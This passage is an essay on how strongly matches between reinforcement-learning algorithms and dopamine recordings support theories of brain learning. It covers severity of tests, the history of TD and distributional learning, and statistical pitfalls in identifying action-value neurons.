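Vijay Namboodiri, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Francisco, who has proposed a rival theory, thinks this freedom is dangerous. He told The Transmitter that prediction error models "could literally fit everything" if the modeller can choose the inputs. Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme replied that Namboodiri's experiments may have refuted one version of the model without refuting the whole class. Namboodiri grants this but objects that no single version captures all the known results, and that animals can't be using different algorithms in different studies. If he is right, the reported matches may support many different models rather than one.

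Even defenders have changed the theory. In *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond* (2024), Gershman, Assad and colleagues call the original version "probably too simple" and defend an extended one, which must account for signals that ramp up as animals approach a reward and for responses to sights and movements. The extension may well be correct, but it gives the theory more ways to fit the data, so a good fit is weaker evidence unless the extension also rules something out. The Psychonomic Society's *Freedom of choice vs. undisclosed flexibility* applies the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" to such choices in model-based research. Some critics go further and argue that standard analyses can find value signals in activity unrelated to value.

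Finally, the evidence may depend on which work gets funded and published. Dudman worries that scientists give grants to people whose theories fit comfortably with their own. The psychologist Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, listed ten factors that distort a research literature. He thought their effects were usually large, variable and unknown, and often worked in opposite directions, so a reader can't correct for them by counting papers for and against. Meehl was writing about weak theories that predict only that two things will correlate. TD learning can predict much more, but his warning still applies to the claim that firing rises with the TD error, because that is a claim about a correlation.

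### How far observation depends on theory

The philosopher N. R. Hanson argued in 1958 that what scientists observe depends partly on what they already believe. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists working within different frameworks may see different things when they look in the same place. Strong versions of this idea make it hard to explain how data could ever overturn a theory. The case against the dopamine matches requires only a weak version, in which theory affects which parts of a recording researchers treat as signal and which as noise.

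In the 1980s, for example, researchers who saw brief bursts of dopamine firing took them as a sign that the brain was preparing the animal to act. In the 1990s, theorists reinterpreted such bursts as prediction errors. *What does dopamine mean?* (Berke, 2018) argues that dopamine serves both learning and motivation, and that even split-second changes in it can promote movement. New experiments helped drive these shifts, so the choice of interpretation wasn't arbitrary. But a burst after an unexpected reward fits all three interpretations, so someone who knows only one may count the burst as support for it.

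### What makes a good fit persuasive

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), the psychologists Roberts and Pashler argued that researchers often give a theory too much credit for fitting the data closely. A good fit doesn't show what results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, or whether any of them was likely in the first place. All three matter for dopamine. The freedom to choose situations makes it hard to say what TD learning could not fit. A recording may not distinguish a large disappointment from a moderate one. And if every serious theory predicts that a surprising reward excites these neurons, observing that excitement doesn't favour any one theory over the others.

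Roberts and Pashler claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, three of them from outside psychology, including the work of the astronomer Johannes Kepler. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that those three were good practice, because it was clear which data would have contradicted the theory. They were therefore objecting to fits that could hardly have failed, and the dopamine work should be judged by the same standard. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, also argues that strong support requires a test the theory might plausibly have failed.

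The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a similar standard severity. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Severity depends on the whole procedure, including what the researchers would have done with a different result. If a team would have kept changing its model until it fit, its test was not severe, even if the first model fit.

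An experiment published in 2020 comes closer to this standard. Some researchers had suggested that dopamine signals value itself, partly because it ramps up as an animal nears a reward. As one of the scientists involved explains in The Transmitter, his group put mice in virtual reality and teleported them closer to a reward or farther from it. A jump forward raises value, so a value signal should rise and stay high, whereas the TD error, which depends on the change in value, should rise and then fall back. Dopamine signals in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, rose briefly after forward jumps and dropped briefly after backward ones. This contradicted the simple value account and fit the TD account, which could easily have failed the test. The result doesn't rule out other theories that predict the same pattern.

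When a paper compares its theory only with chance, it is easy to miss that a rival theory may predict the same match. Suppose a match has probability 0.9 if TD learning is right and 0.1 if the neuron's activity has nothing to do with reward. The likelihood ratio is 9, which looks like strong evidence for TD learning. But if the match also has probability 0.9 under a rival theory, the ratio between the two theories is 1, and the experiment doesn't help to choose between them.

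### What happens when researchers try ten algorithms

Trying many algorithms and reporting the successes can greatly weaken evidence. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates of what happened in dopamine research. Suppose a team chooses one algorithm and fixes one test in advance. The probability of a match is 0.9 if the brain uses the algorithm and 0.1 if it doesn't, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 9.

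Now suppose the team tests ten algorithms, with the same two probabilities for each, and reports only that at least one matched. If none is right, each test has a 0.9 chance of correctly finding no match, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance of at least one false match is therefore about 0.65. If exactly one algorithm is right, the team finds no match only if it misses the right algorithm and correctly rejects the other nine. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.04, so the chance of at least one match is about 0.96.

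| What the report states | Probability if the algorithm, or one of the ten, is right | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one chosen algorithm matched | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| At least one of ten matched | 0.96 | 0.65 | about 1.5 |

The single test would raise even odds to 9 to 1, while the report on ten algorithms would raise them to only about 3 to 2. In Mayo's terms, if there was nothing to find, the single test had a 0.9 chance of finding nothing, and the ten tests together had a 0.35 chance.

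This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that, given which algorithm is right, an error in one test does not change the chance of an error in another. Real tests would often use the same neurons and closely related algorithms, so false matches would tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where the wrong algorithms all match or all fail as a group, the chance of any false match when none is right returns to 0.1 and the ratio to about 9. Testing ten minor variants of TD learning therefore weakens the evidence from a match much less than testing ten unrelated algorithms would, although a match with one variant is also little help in identifying which variant is right.

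Disclosing all ten tests restores the evidence for the algorithm that matched. If only algorithm A matched, the other nine failures are just as probable if A is right as if none is. They therefore cancel out, and the likelihood ratio for A against "none is right" is again 0.9/0.1, or 9. The shorter report was weaker evidence because it left out which algorithm had matched and how many had failed.

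But disclosure doesn't make A likely to be right. Suppose that before the tests, each algorithm had a 5% chance of being right and there was a 50% chance that none was. After one match and nine failures, A has a probability of 45%, the other nine share 5%, and the probability that none is right is still 50%. One false match is the number to expect if all ten algorithms are wrong. The result made A nine times as probable, but A started low because it was one of ten guesses. A team with a good reason to try A first would have started with a higher probability and ended with a much stronger case.

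It is hard to know how many tries it took to find the reported matches, because a team that compares an AI algorithm with its recordings and finds no match may never write up the result. A team can also make several tries with the same algorithm. For example, combining five time windows with two rules for which neurons to include gives ten analyses, though these would overlap heavily.

### Prediction and fitting after the fact

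Many people think a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for explaining one its makers already knew. *State of the field*, a survey of this debate, describes a scientist who pretends to have predicted data she already had. She is claiming more support than she has, which assumes that accommodation (fitting known data) is worth less than prediction.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A model overfits when it captures accidents of one data set that won't recur in the next. For example, a curve with as many adjustable parts as data points can pass through every point and still predict the next one badly. A theory that fits old data with few adjustable parts doesn't run the same risk,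 so whether the theory came before the data matters less than the precautions the scientists took.

By this standard, the first dopamine matches look fairly good. Gadye (2021), in *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error*, recounts that Schultz was studying how dopamine neurons contribute to movement, which might have helped to explain Parkinson's disease. He wasn't looking for TD errors, and theorists only later applied the algorithm to such recordings. That was accommodation, but the TD rule is short and wasn't built to fit those neurons. Overfitting is a greater risk in the later repairs, such as a clock that resets at just the right moment. Those repairs gain support by correctly predicting the results of experiments run after the modellers proposed them.

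Accommodation even has an advantage here. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that if scientists designed a hypothesis to fit data that already existed, they are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated those data. The same reasoning seems to apply to unconscious bias, since the hope of finding a TD error can't have influenced Schultz's early recordings.

The distributional match is harder to classify as prediction or accommodation. According to *Étude in algorithmic neuroscience*, the recordings came from an earlier study by Neir Eshel, Naoshige Uchida and others, so the data were older than the hypothesis. Dellsén notes that philosophers once commonly separated the two by whether the hypothesis or the data came first, and on that definition this was accommodation. But many now ask whether anyone designed the hypothesis to fit the data, and Dabney and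 colleagues took theirs from AI. That makes the result closer to a prediction, though an imperfect one, because Uchida also took part in the 2020 study and knew the recordings, and the team still had to choose its analysis with the data available. Specifying the neurons, the time window and the slopes before recording began would have left less room for doubt.

### The "hiding in plain sight" reply

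Dabney and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that theory misled them. They say some evidence for the differences they describe between dopamine neurons was already "hiding in plain sight", which would explain why nobody had reported them. Several earlier studies had found that dopamine neurons varied in how strongly they responded to good and bad surprises, but those researchers had treated this variation as incidental, as measurement error, or as a problem for the prediction error theory. One of the first studies of how dopamine neurons respond to the probability of reward mentioned their diversity only in a footnote.

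The usual analysis, which averaged responses across neurons, also removed the differences between them. In the earlier example of the gamble, a reward of 4 produced errors of +1, 0 and −1 in three neurons. Their average is 0, the same as if none of the neurons had responded, so averaging hides the pattern that the distributional theory predicts. If ordinary TD learning is right, averaging seems like a harmless way to reduce noise. In papers of 2015 and 2016, Uchida's laboratory had itself concluded that neighbouring dopamine neurons respond very similarly. The 2020 study reanalysed recordings from that earlier work and found important differences between the neurons.

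So researchers guided by one theory can overlook a pattern that another theory would lead them to notice. The researchers who first reported the variation had no distributional theory to support, which makes it less likely that the 2020 team created the variation by looking for it.

Critics can accept this and still object that variation alone doesn't show a distributional code, because other theories predict variation too. Daw and his colleagues now propose that each dopamine neuron gets information about only part of the world, and so signals prediction errors for its own set of features. Their account also implies that averaging across neurons discards something important, but not information about the distribution of rewards. The stronger evidence for a distributional code is the link between reversal points and slopes, which the old footnote didn't report.

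If relying on a single theory can make researchers miss half the data, the natural remedy is to have more than one. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Namboodiri calls for new models that experiments could prove wrong. Samuel Gershman, who defends the prediction-error theory, thinks the field already does fairly well here, because researchers know which models they are comparing and design experiments to distinguish them. He told The Transmitter that he would drop the theory "on a dime" if shown compelling enough evidence.

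### Which kinds of guidance weaken the evidence

Guidance from a theory weakens the evidence from a match when it makes the match more likely even if the theory is false. Taking a hypothesis from AI doesn't do this. If dopamine neurons had no distributional code, taking the idea from a program that plays Atari games would not have made their slopes and reversal points more likely to line up. Borrowing can even strengthen the evidence, because researchers with a good reason to try one algorithm may try fewer others, which leaves fewer chances for an accidental match.

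Designing a task around a theory can strengthen or weaken the test. The teleport experiment was derived from the TD equation, and it was a strong test because the equation and its rival predicted different results. A task in which both predict the same burst is just as theory-guided but does much less to show which is right.

Choosing neurons, time windows or versions of a model because they produce a match weakens the evidence. These choices are mostly harmless if researchers make them before seeing the results, base them on something unrelated to the result, or check the final version on new recordings. Leaving out failures also weakens the evidence, so researchers should report every analysis they tried.

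Theory can also guide research in a way that affects the large claims more than the small ones. *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology* (Oberauer and Lewandowsky, 2019) distinguishes research that tests a theory from research that only uses the theory to decide where to look for effects that would support it. The 2020 study did both. Its specific hypothesis about dopamine neurons could have failed, so its success is real evidence for that hypothesis. But if it had failed, few people would have given up the broader idea that brains use algorithms like those in AI. They would probably have tried another algorithm. The experiment therefore did little to test the broader idea, and its result should count as only weak evidence for it.

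## Whether the algorithms were discovered independently

If AI researchers copied a learning rule from animals, finding that rule in an animal's brain doesn't show that brains and engineers reached it independently. TD learning draws heavily on animal psychology. Distributional learning builds on TD learning, but its new part seems to have come from engineers and statisticians, so that part is the better candidate for convergence.

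### From animal conditioning to TD learning

In 1951 the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller proposed that each reward raises the probability of the rewarded response by a fraction of the difference between its current value and its maximum. *Does the Dopaminergic Error Signal Act Like a Cached-Value Prediction Error?* (Sharpe and Schoenbaum, 2018) treats this as an ancestor of Rescorla and Wagner's rule. The arithmetic is similar, but the animal in Bush and Mosteller's model doesn't predict anything. The idea of prediction came from Leon Kamin's blocking experiments of 1969, which suggested that animals learn about a cue only when the reward surprises them. Rescorla and Wagner then applied this kind of arithmetic to the difference between the reward and the combined prediction of all the cues present.

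Engineers already had almost the same rule as Rescorla and Wagner. In 1960 Widrow and Hoff published a method for training simple pattern-recognition machines by correcting each connection in proportion to the machine's error. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out that the two rules are essentially identical. If the psychologists didn't know the engineers' work, the two groups found the rule independently. But the rule uses a simple prediction error and is so easy to find that the coincidence isn't very surprising.

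The TD error has one more term. Remove γV(next) from

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

and what remains is r − V(now), which is Rescorla and Wagner's error except that TD learning computes it at every moment. The extra term also has roots in animal psychology. Psychologists knew that a cue repeatedly paired with food becomes rewarding in itself, and can then train the animal to respond to another cue. They call such a cue a secondary reinforcer. V(next) plays the same role, because moving into a more valuable situation produces a positive error even when no food arrives.

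Marvin Minsky may have been the first to see, in 1954, that machines could use secondary reinforcement. The work that led to modern TD learning began later with Harry Klopf, who proposed in 1972 that each neuron treats excitation as a reward and inhibition as a punishment. Sutton developed Klopf's ideas in 1978 and tied them more closely to experiments on animals. According to Sharpe and Schoenbaum, the model that Sutton and Barto published in 1981 combined Rescorla and Wagner's prediction error with Donald Hebb's principle that a connection strengthens when one neuron repeatedly makes another fire. In that version, reward strengthened the link between a cue and a response. By 1987 Sutton and Barto had changed the model so that the cue itself acquired value, which passed back from the reward one moment at a time. In 1988 Sutton presented TD learning as a general method of prediction that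 required neither an animal nor a task to control. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, call this the first theoretical formulation of TD learning, whose origins they trace to Rescorla and Wagner.

The TD model also predicted an effect in animals that nobody had observed when Sutton and Barto introduced it. Suppose an animal has learned that one cue predicts an outcome, and the experimenter adds a second cue that starts earlier. The model predicts that the animal will learn about the added cue and that the original cue will lose strength, whereas blocking would lead one to expect little learning about the added cue. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham tested this in 1987 on the rabbit's third eyelid, which closes in response to a cue after conditioning, and the prediction held. TD learning had therefore passed a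 test as a model of animal behaviour before anyone compared it with dopamine.

### Routes that did not start from animals

Some engineers reached the same idea with little or no help from psychology. Subramanian and colleagues cite Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as the earliest known use of TD learning in AI. Samuel didn't mention animal learning. He apparently started from Claude Shannon's suggestion that a chess program could score positions and improve its scoring as it played. In 1977 Ian Witten published what is now known as the one-step TD rule, as part of a controller that learned from experience. Sutton and Barto came across his paper only in 1981, when they were finishing related work. Witten's controller descended from earlier trial-and-error machines, and trial and error was a psychologist's idea, so his work wasn't completely independent of psychology. Samuel's program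 seems to be the clearest case of an engineer finding the idea independently.

Another source was optimal control, the study of how to steer a system over time at the lowest cost. In the 1950s Richard Bellman showed that correct values must satisfy a consistency condition:

V(now) = the average of r + γV(next)

The TD error measures how far one observed step departs from Bellman's equation, and *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) introduces it this way. If a learner's TD errors average zero in every situation, its values satisfy the equation. This gives a reason to think the TD learning rule is good that doesn't depend on evidence from animals.

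The people who developed TD learning didn't start from Bellman's equation. Chris Watkins later made the connection explicit, and his *Turing Award 2025* describes how. At a conference in 1987, he asked a speaker whether they had done any work on animal learning. Sutton liked the question and gave him some papers, including one from 1983 in which Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson had trained a program to balance a pole. Watkins thought its algorithm "seemed curiously unrelated to other theory". He found the theory he wanted in a 1962 book on dynamic programming, Bellman's family of methods for solving control problems. Those methods required knowing in advance how the environment worked. Watkins asked what an agent could do if it had to learn this one step at a time, and his 1989 thesis treated reinforcement learning as dynamic programming done in this incremental way.

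Sutton and Barto had a working algorithm, built largely from ideas about animal learning, before Watkins supplied much of the mathematics that explained it. The link between TD learning and optimal control is evidence that the method is good, but it is weaker evidence that engineers found it independently, because the version that reached neuroscience came through psychology.

### How theorists came to the dopamine recordings

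The recordings, by contrast, grew out of Schultz's research on movement. In experiments published in 1990, Ranulfo Romo and Schultz trained two monkeys to reach into a bin for food. To compare self-started movements with prompted ones, they let the monkeys reach whenever they chose in one task and used the opening of the bin as a prompt in another. The neurons responded much more to the food and its signals than to the movements, so the laboratory went on to study how these responses changed as monkeys learned. There is no sign that TD learning shaped the early experiments.

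The theorists who explained the results, by contrast, already knew the algorithm well. Peter Dayan had worked on the mathematics of TD learning. Watkins recalls that Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, contacted him about a gap in his proof that Q-learning, a related algorithm, settles on the right values. They published a corrected proof in 1992. That same year, Dayan, Read Montague, Terrence Sejnowski and Steven Quartz connected TD errors to dopamine in a conference abstract. Montague, Dayan, Sejnowski and others used results from Schultz's group in a 1993 paper, and in 1996 Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski set out the full hypothesis. Schultz, Dayan and Montague wrote the 1997 paper that made it famous. Several others, including Barto, drew the same connection in the mid-1990s.

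To compare the algorithm with neurons, these theorists had to make some choices. The choices were reasonable, but the theorists already knew what the recordings looked like. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so they let its normal rate stand for an error of zero. They also gave every moment after a cue its own adjustable weight so that the model could learn when a reward was due. Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that "virtually nothing" was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over such periods.

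The 1997 paper made two predictions for future experiments. The first was that neurons given several cues in a row would come to respond only to the earliest reliable one. The second was that if the experimenter then left out a cue in the middle, firing would dip when that cue was due. Schultz's group had already reported in 1993 that responses moved to the earlier cue when monkeys received two, so only the second prediction was clearly a forecast.

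### Did neuroscience borrow from AI, or AI from psychology?

Dabney and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the reward prediction error theory of dopamine "derives from" AI research on reinforcement learning. Sharpe and Schoenbaum start with earlier models of learning. They write that prediction errors had been central to these models for 50 years before anyone found the signal in the brain. Schultz and colleagues had written in 1997 that the TD algorithm was "originally inspired by behavioral data on how animals actually learn predictions".

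The 2020 description is right about the last step. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski took a specific formula from machine learning, and its comparison of successive values explained the timing of dopamine responses, which Rescorla and Wagner's rule could not. Sharpe and Schoenbaum agree that this choice mattered, but they regret that neuroscientists who adopted the TD model also adopted its narrower view of learning. Many psychologists had come to think prediction errors help animals learn which events follow which, such as that a tone means banana pellets. In the TD model, a cue acquires only a number for how good the future looks, with no record of what the reward will be.

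Sharpe and Schoenbaum are right about the earlier steps, although 50 years is a generous estimate of the lead. It counts from models like Bush and Mosteller's, which did not include predictions. The lead was about 20 years if we count from Kamin's experiments or from Rescorla and Wagner's model. That is still long enough to rule out the idea that AI researchers invented prediction errors and neuroscientists then unexpectedly found them in animals.

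### Where distributional learning came from

The distributional algorithm has less animal ancestry, though researchers had given gains and losses unequal weight long before 2017. In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier published a version of TD learning for agents that care about risk. It multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ is a number between −1 and 1. In the notation used earlier, this gives

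τ = (1 − κ)/2

so an agent with κ = 0.5 has τ = 0.25. Offered the gamble between 2 and 6, it settles at 3 and undervalues the gamble compared with its average of 4. Mihatsch and Neuneier wanted a cautious agent, so one predictor with one setting was enough, whereas a distributional learner needs many.

Statisticians had studied expectiles since the 1980s, and neuroscientists had suggested that D1 and D2 cells in the striatum learn mainly from positive and negative errors respectively. So several of the relevant ideas already existed. But the algorithm that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos published in 2017 was the histogram version, which didn't weight positive and negative errors unequally, and the way engineers developed later versions from it doesn't look like an attempt to copy dopamine neurons.

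Distributional learning is not fully independent of animal psychology, because it still uses the TD error, which came from that field. Dabney, who helped write the 2017 algorithm, also led the 2020 study. He and his colleagues probably chose the expectile version because it suits neurons, which is sensible modelling but makes the choice less independent of the brain.

### How DeepMind came to the Harvard data

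The collaboration grew out of a summer course, according to *Beyond Pavlov*, a Harvard news article about the 2020 paper. On Naoshige Uchida's advice, Clara Starkweather, who had been a graduate student in his laboratory, took a computational neuroscience course at NYU Shanghai, where she met Matthew Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. She says his group later "reached out to me to test some of their new theories" against data she had collected in mice. Uchida also says that people at DeepMind "came up with the idea that this could be actually used on the brain". His laboratory already had recordings suitable for testing DeepMind's algorithm.

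The recordings came from the ventral tegmental area. Starkweather says she had collected the data, while *Étude in algorithmic neuroscience* credits Eshel's earlier study, but on either account the laboratory had finished recording before DeepMind proposed the test. The laboratory had made the earlier recordings to study ordinary prediction errors, and it concluded at the time that the neurons responded alike. A distributional code requires nearly the opposite, so there is no reason to think the experimenters designed the task to produce one.

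Using old data also had a disadvantage, because the team was limited to conditions the laboratory had already run. Starkweather says that "ideally, experiments can be conducted with the goal of testing a computational hypothesis". Such an experiment could have included conditions in which the distributional theory and its rivals predict different results.

Her phrase "some of their new theories" could mean that DeepMind brought more than one. If it brought several and published the one that worked, the match is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reasons that applied to the team with ten algorithms. But she may have been speaking loosely or have meant several parts of one theory. A list of everything the group tried would settle the question.

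### Independence of the idea, the data and the analysis

"Independent" can mean three things here. An idea is independent if the algorithm's inventors didn't take it from research on the animals whose brains later seemed to match it. Data are independent if the experimenters didn't record them to test the algorithm. An analysis is independent if its choices don't depend on anyone's hope for a match, either because the analysts have no attachment to the algorithm or because they fixed their methods before seeing the data.

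| Independence of | TD error | Distributional code |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Low: Sutton and Barto built on models of animal conditioning, though Samuel did not | Fairly high for the set of varied predictors, low for the TD error it builds on |
| The data | High: Schultz's early experiments were about movement | High for the distributional idea, but the laboratory was already studying prediction errors |
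| The analysis | Low: experts in TD learning chose the model with the recordings in view | Low: a designer of the 2017 algorithm led the study, and Uchida knew the data |

Whether the idea was independent matters most for judging convergence, while independent data and analysis matter more for judging whether the match is real. A team could borrow an algorithm from animals and still test it fairly, and a careless analysis could appear to find an algorithm in any brain even if engineers invented it with no knowledge of animals. Both matches are strong on independent data but weak on independent analysis, so either would be more convincing if an outside group fixed its analysis in advance and found the match in new recordings. The two matches differ most clearly in how independent the idea was.

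### What a copied algorithm can show

Suppose an engineer watches horses move, infers what joints they must have, and builds a robot with those joints. An anatomist later finds the same joints in a horse. The engineer deserves credit for the correct inference, but she and evolution did not arrive at the design independently, because she based hers on how horses move.

The TD match is mostly like this. Sutton and Barto inferred a learning rule from animal behavior, and neuroscientists later found a signal in animals that resembles the rule's error term. Sharpe and Schoenbaum say the discovery gave models of animal learning "some street credibility", which is about the right conclusion.

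The match is stronger evidence for the behavioural model than for convergence. It supports the model because it is more probable if animals learn by something like the TD rule than if they don't. If they do learn this way, the reason might be that the method is excellent, or that they inherited it and never needed anything better. The match is equally probable either way, so it gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. The recordings can support the first explanation only indirectly, by making it more likely that animals use the rule at all, and experiments like the one on rabbits had already provided some of that support.

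A defender of convergence can fairly reply that copying explains why engineers tried TD learning, but not why they kept it. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, used TD learning in 1992, and later versions played near the level of the best humans. That success is good evidence that TD learning works, but it would be equally good evidence if dopamine neurons had nothing to do with prediction errors. To judge from this success whether animals tend to have good methods, we would need to know how many other ideas engineers took from animal learning, and whether they kept a larger share of those than of the ideas they came up with themselves.

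## Whether standard analyses can find value signals that are not there

Even when researchers choose their theory, task and neurons fairly, they will report false matches between the brain and an algorithm if unrelated neurons often pass the statistical test for a match. The best-documented case concerns action values, the rewards a learner expects from particular actions, such as turning left in a maze. By 2018 most researchers accepted that many neurons in the striatum, the main target of dopamine, represent action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argued in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* that all the studies behind this belief had at least one of two flaws.

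### How researchers identify an action-value neuron

In a typical experiment, a rat or monkey chooses between two actions hundreds of times. Each action pays off with a probability that stays fixed for a block of trials and then changes. The experimenter can't observe what the animal expects, so the analyst infers it from the choices:

1. Assume a learning rule. The usual one updates the value of the chosen action by Q ← Q + α(R − Q), where R is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and leaves the other action's value alone.
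2. Assume that the animal tends to choose the action with the higher value, with a second parameter, β, for how strong this tendency is.
3. Find the α and β that make the animal's actual choices most probable, and use them to compute two values, Q₁ and Q₂, for every trial.
4. Regress each neuron's spike count on Q₁ and Q₂ to estimate how the count changes with each.
5. Count a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing has a significant relation to exactly one of the two values.

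Prominent studies that used this method put 10 to 40% of striatal neurons in this class, depending on the significance threshold. With a 5% threshold and two values to test, about 10% of neurons unrelated to either value should pass by chance.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein first tried the method on 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing followed one of the two values. It identified 42% of them and missed many of the others because spike counts are noisy.

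### Neurons that drift at random

They then simulated neurons whose firing rates took a small random step up or down on every trial, and paired them with action values from unrelated sessions. Again, 42% passed. A value neuron is therefore no more likely to pass than a drifting one, so the likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is 1.

The test fails because its significance threshold assumes that every trial is a separate piece of evidence. Action values change slowly: with α = 0.1, a reward moves a value of 0.5 only to 0.55. If a neuron's firing also changes slowly and happens to be high while Q₁ is high, both will probably still be high on the next trial and the one after. The simulated sessions averaged 174 trials but had only four blocks, so firing and value had few separate opportunities to rise or fall together. Coincidental matches are therefore common, but the test counts them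 as if they had held up over 174 independent trials. When the simulated neurons didn't drift, slightly fewer than 10% passed, as expected by chance.

Lengthening the experiment by doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the share of false matches. For neurons whose activity drifts at random, the share should even rise with more trials, because weaker correlations then count as significant.

Real neurons need not drift in this way, so Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also paired real recordings with unrelated, simulated action values. In the motor cortex of a monkey doing a different task, 36% of neurons passed the test. In the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, which heard tones and made no choices, 23% passed. In two areas of the rat basal ganglia, the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, 43% passed. Those rats had been learning from rewards, but the values in the analysis came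 from simulated sessions.

Two earlier studies had noted that standard analyses can find value signals that are not there. One shuffled spike counts within each block to see how strong a correlation could arise by chance, and the other added each neuron's recent spike counts to the regression. Both methods still identified too many unrelated neurons as encoding value.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a different check, now known as session permutation. A true action-value neuron should follow the values from its own session more closely than those from other days. The analyst regresses the neuron's activity on values from many sessions and counts it as an action-value neuron only if the values from its own session fit unusually well compared with the rest. In simulations, 29% of the value neurons passed, while drifting neurons passed at about the chance rate of 10%. When they applied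 the check to the basal ganglia recordings, using the rats' own action values and a stricter 1% threshold, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

The check misses some true value neurons, but in the simulations it lowered the share detected only from 42% to 29%. The share fell much more in the rats, which suggests that most of the apparent signal was drift, although the tasks and thresholds differed. Studies of the dorsal striatum had reported larger shares of action-value neurons, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not reanalyse those recordings because the raw data were not public.

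### What the corrected tests found

In reply, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed their earlier recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats that had chosen between two arms of a maze for water. They first simulated neurons whose firing was unrelated to value but about as similar from one trial to the next as in the recordings. The standard regression wrongly identified just over 10% of these as value signals, compared with the 5% expected by chance. This false positive rate was still too high, but lower than in the 2018 simulations.

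They then applied four corrections. One was session permutation. Another compared each neuron with pseudosessions, which are sequences of choices simulated by a learning model fitted to the same animal. The other two scrambled when a neuron's firing rose and fell but preserved how quickly it fluctuated. About 5% of the simulated neurons passed each correction.

With pseudosessions and the two scrambling methods, the share of neurons with action-value signals was above chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum, though smaller than with the standard regression. Session permutation tended to give the lowest shares, though they were still above chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. Signals for the value of the action the rat had just chosen were above chance in all eight areas with all four methods.

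Shin and colleagues also objected that session permutation may be too strict. In their experiments, the better arm switched sides at the start of every block of about 40 trials, so action values in any two sessions tended to rise and fall together or move in opposite directions. A true value neuron would then also correlate with values from other sessions, and its correlation with values from its own session might not be strong enough by comparison to pass the test. Pseudosessions have the same weakness because they copy the block order.

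This is a fair objection for experiments with that design, but their preferred scrambling methods have not been tested as hard. In their simulated neurons, only 80% of a fluctuation in firing rate carried over to the next trial, leaving about a tenth after ten trials, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein were worried about drift over tens of trials. This difference may explain why adding recent spike counts to the regression worked in one set of simulations and failed in the other. Pseudosessions could also be too lenient if rats lose motivation as they drink and the learning model leaves this out, because a neuron that follows thirst might then pass as a value neuron.

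Value-related activity therefore seems to be present in many areas, but the percentages from the older analyses are unreliable. Later studies have adopted the corrections. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses pseudosessions to guard against "nonsense correlations" from slow drift, which can arise just because the probe moves in the brain. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* uses session permutation.

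### Neurons that encode choice without value

The second flaw would remain even if no neuron drifted. A learner can improve its choices without estimating how much reward either action brings, by adjusting its policy, the probability of choosing each action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner with a single adjustable number, W, which sets the probability p of choosing action 1. After each trial, W changes by

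ΔW = α(2R − 1)(a − p)

where a is 1 if the learner chose action 1 and 0 if it chose action 2. Suppose p is 0.6 and the learner chooses action 1. A reward raises W by 0.4α, and no reward lowers it by the same amount. The learner repeats what worked and avoids what didn't, but it stores no action values. It still learned to prefer the better action in all four blocks, in 228 trials on average.

An analyst who assumes that this learner has values can still fit the usual model to its choices and compute Q₁ and Q₂. A neuron that encodes p will correlate positively with Q₁ and negatively with Q₂, because in the fitted model a high p comes from a high Q₁ or a low Q₂. But spike counts are noisy, so often only one correlation is significant, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the neuron is uncorrelated with the other value. As a result, 38% of the simulated policy neurons were misclassified as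 action-value neurons. Adding the animal's actual choice to the regression, a common precaution, lowered the share only to 36%.

Their solution uses the sum and the difference of the two values. A policy neuron should correlate with the difference, Q₁ − Q₂. A neuron that encodes how good the situation is overall should correlate with the sum, Q₁ + Q₂. An action-value neuron should correlate with both, since Q₁ is half the sum plus half the difference. The test works only if the two values vary equally, because otherwise the sum and difference are correlated with each other. To deal with drift as well, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein recommended mixing the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, with a colour to indicate which pair applies. They recommended regressing the firing on those probabilities once the animal has learned them.

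In their simulations, the tests differed greatly in how well they separated value neurons from drifting ones:

| Test | Value neurons that passed | Drifting neurons that passed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 42% | 42% | 1 |
| Session permutation | 29% | about 10% | about 3 |
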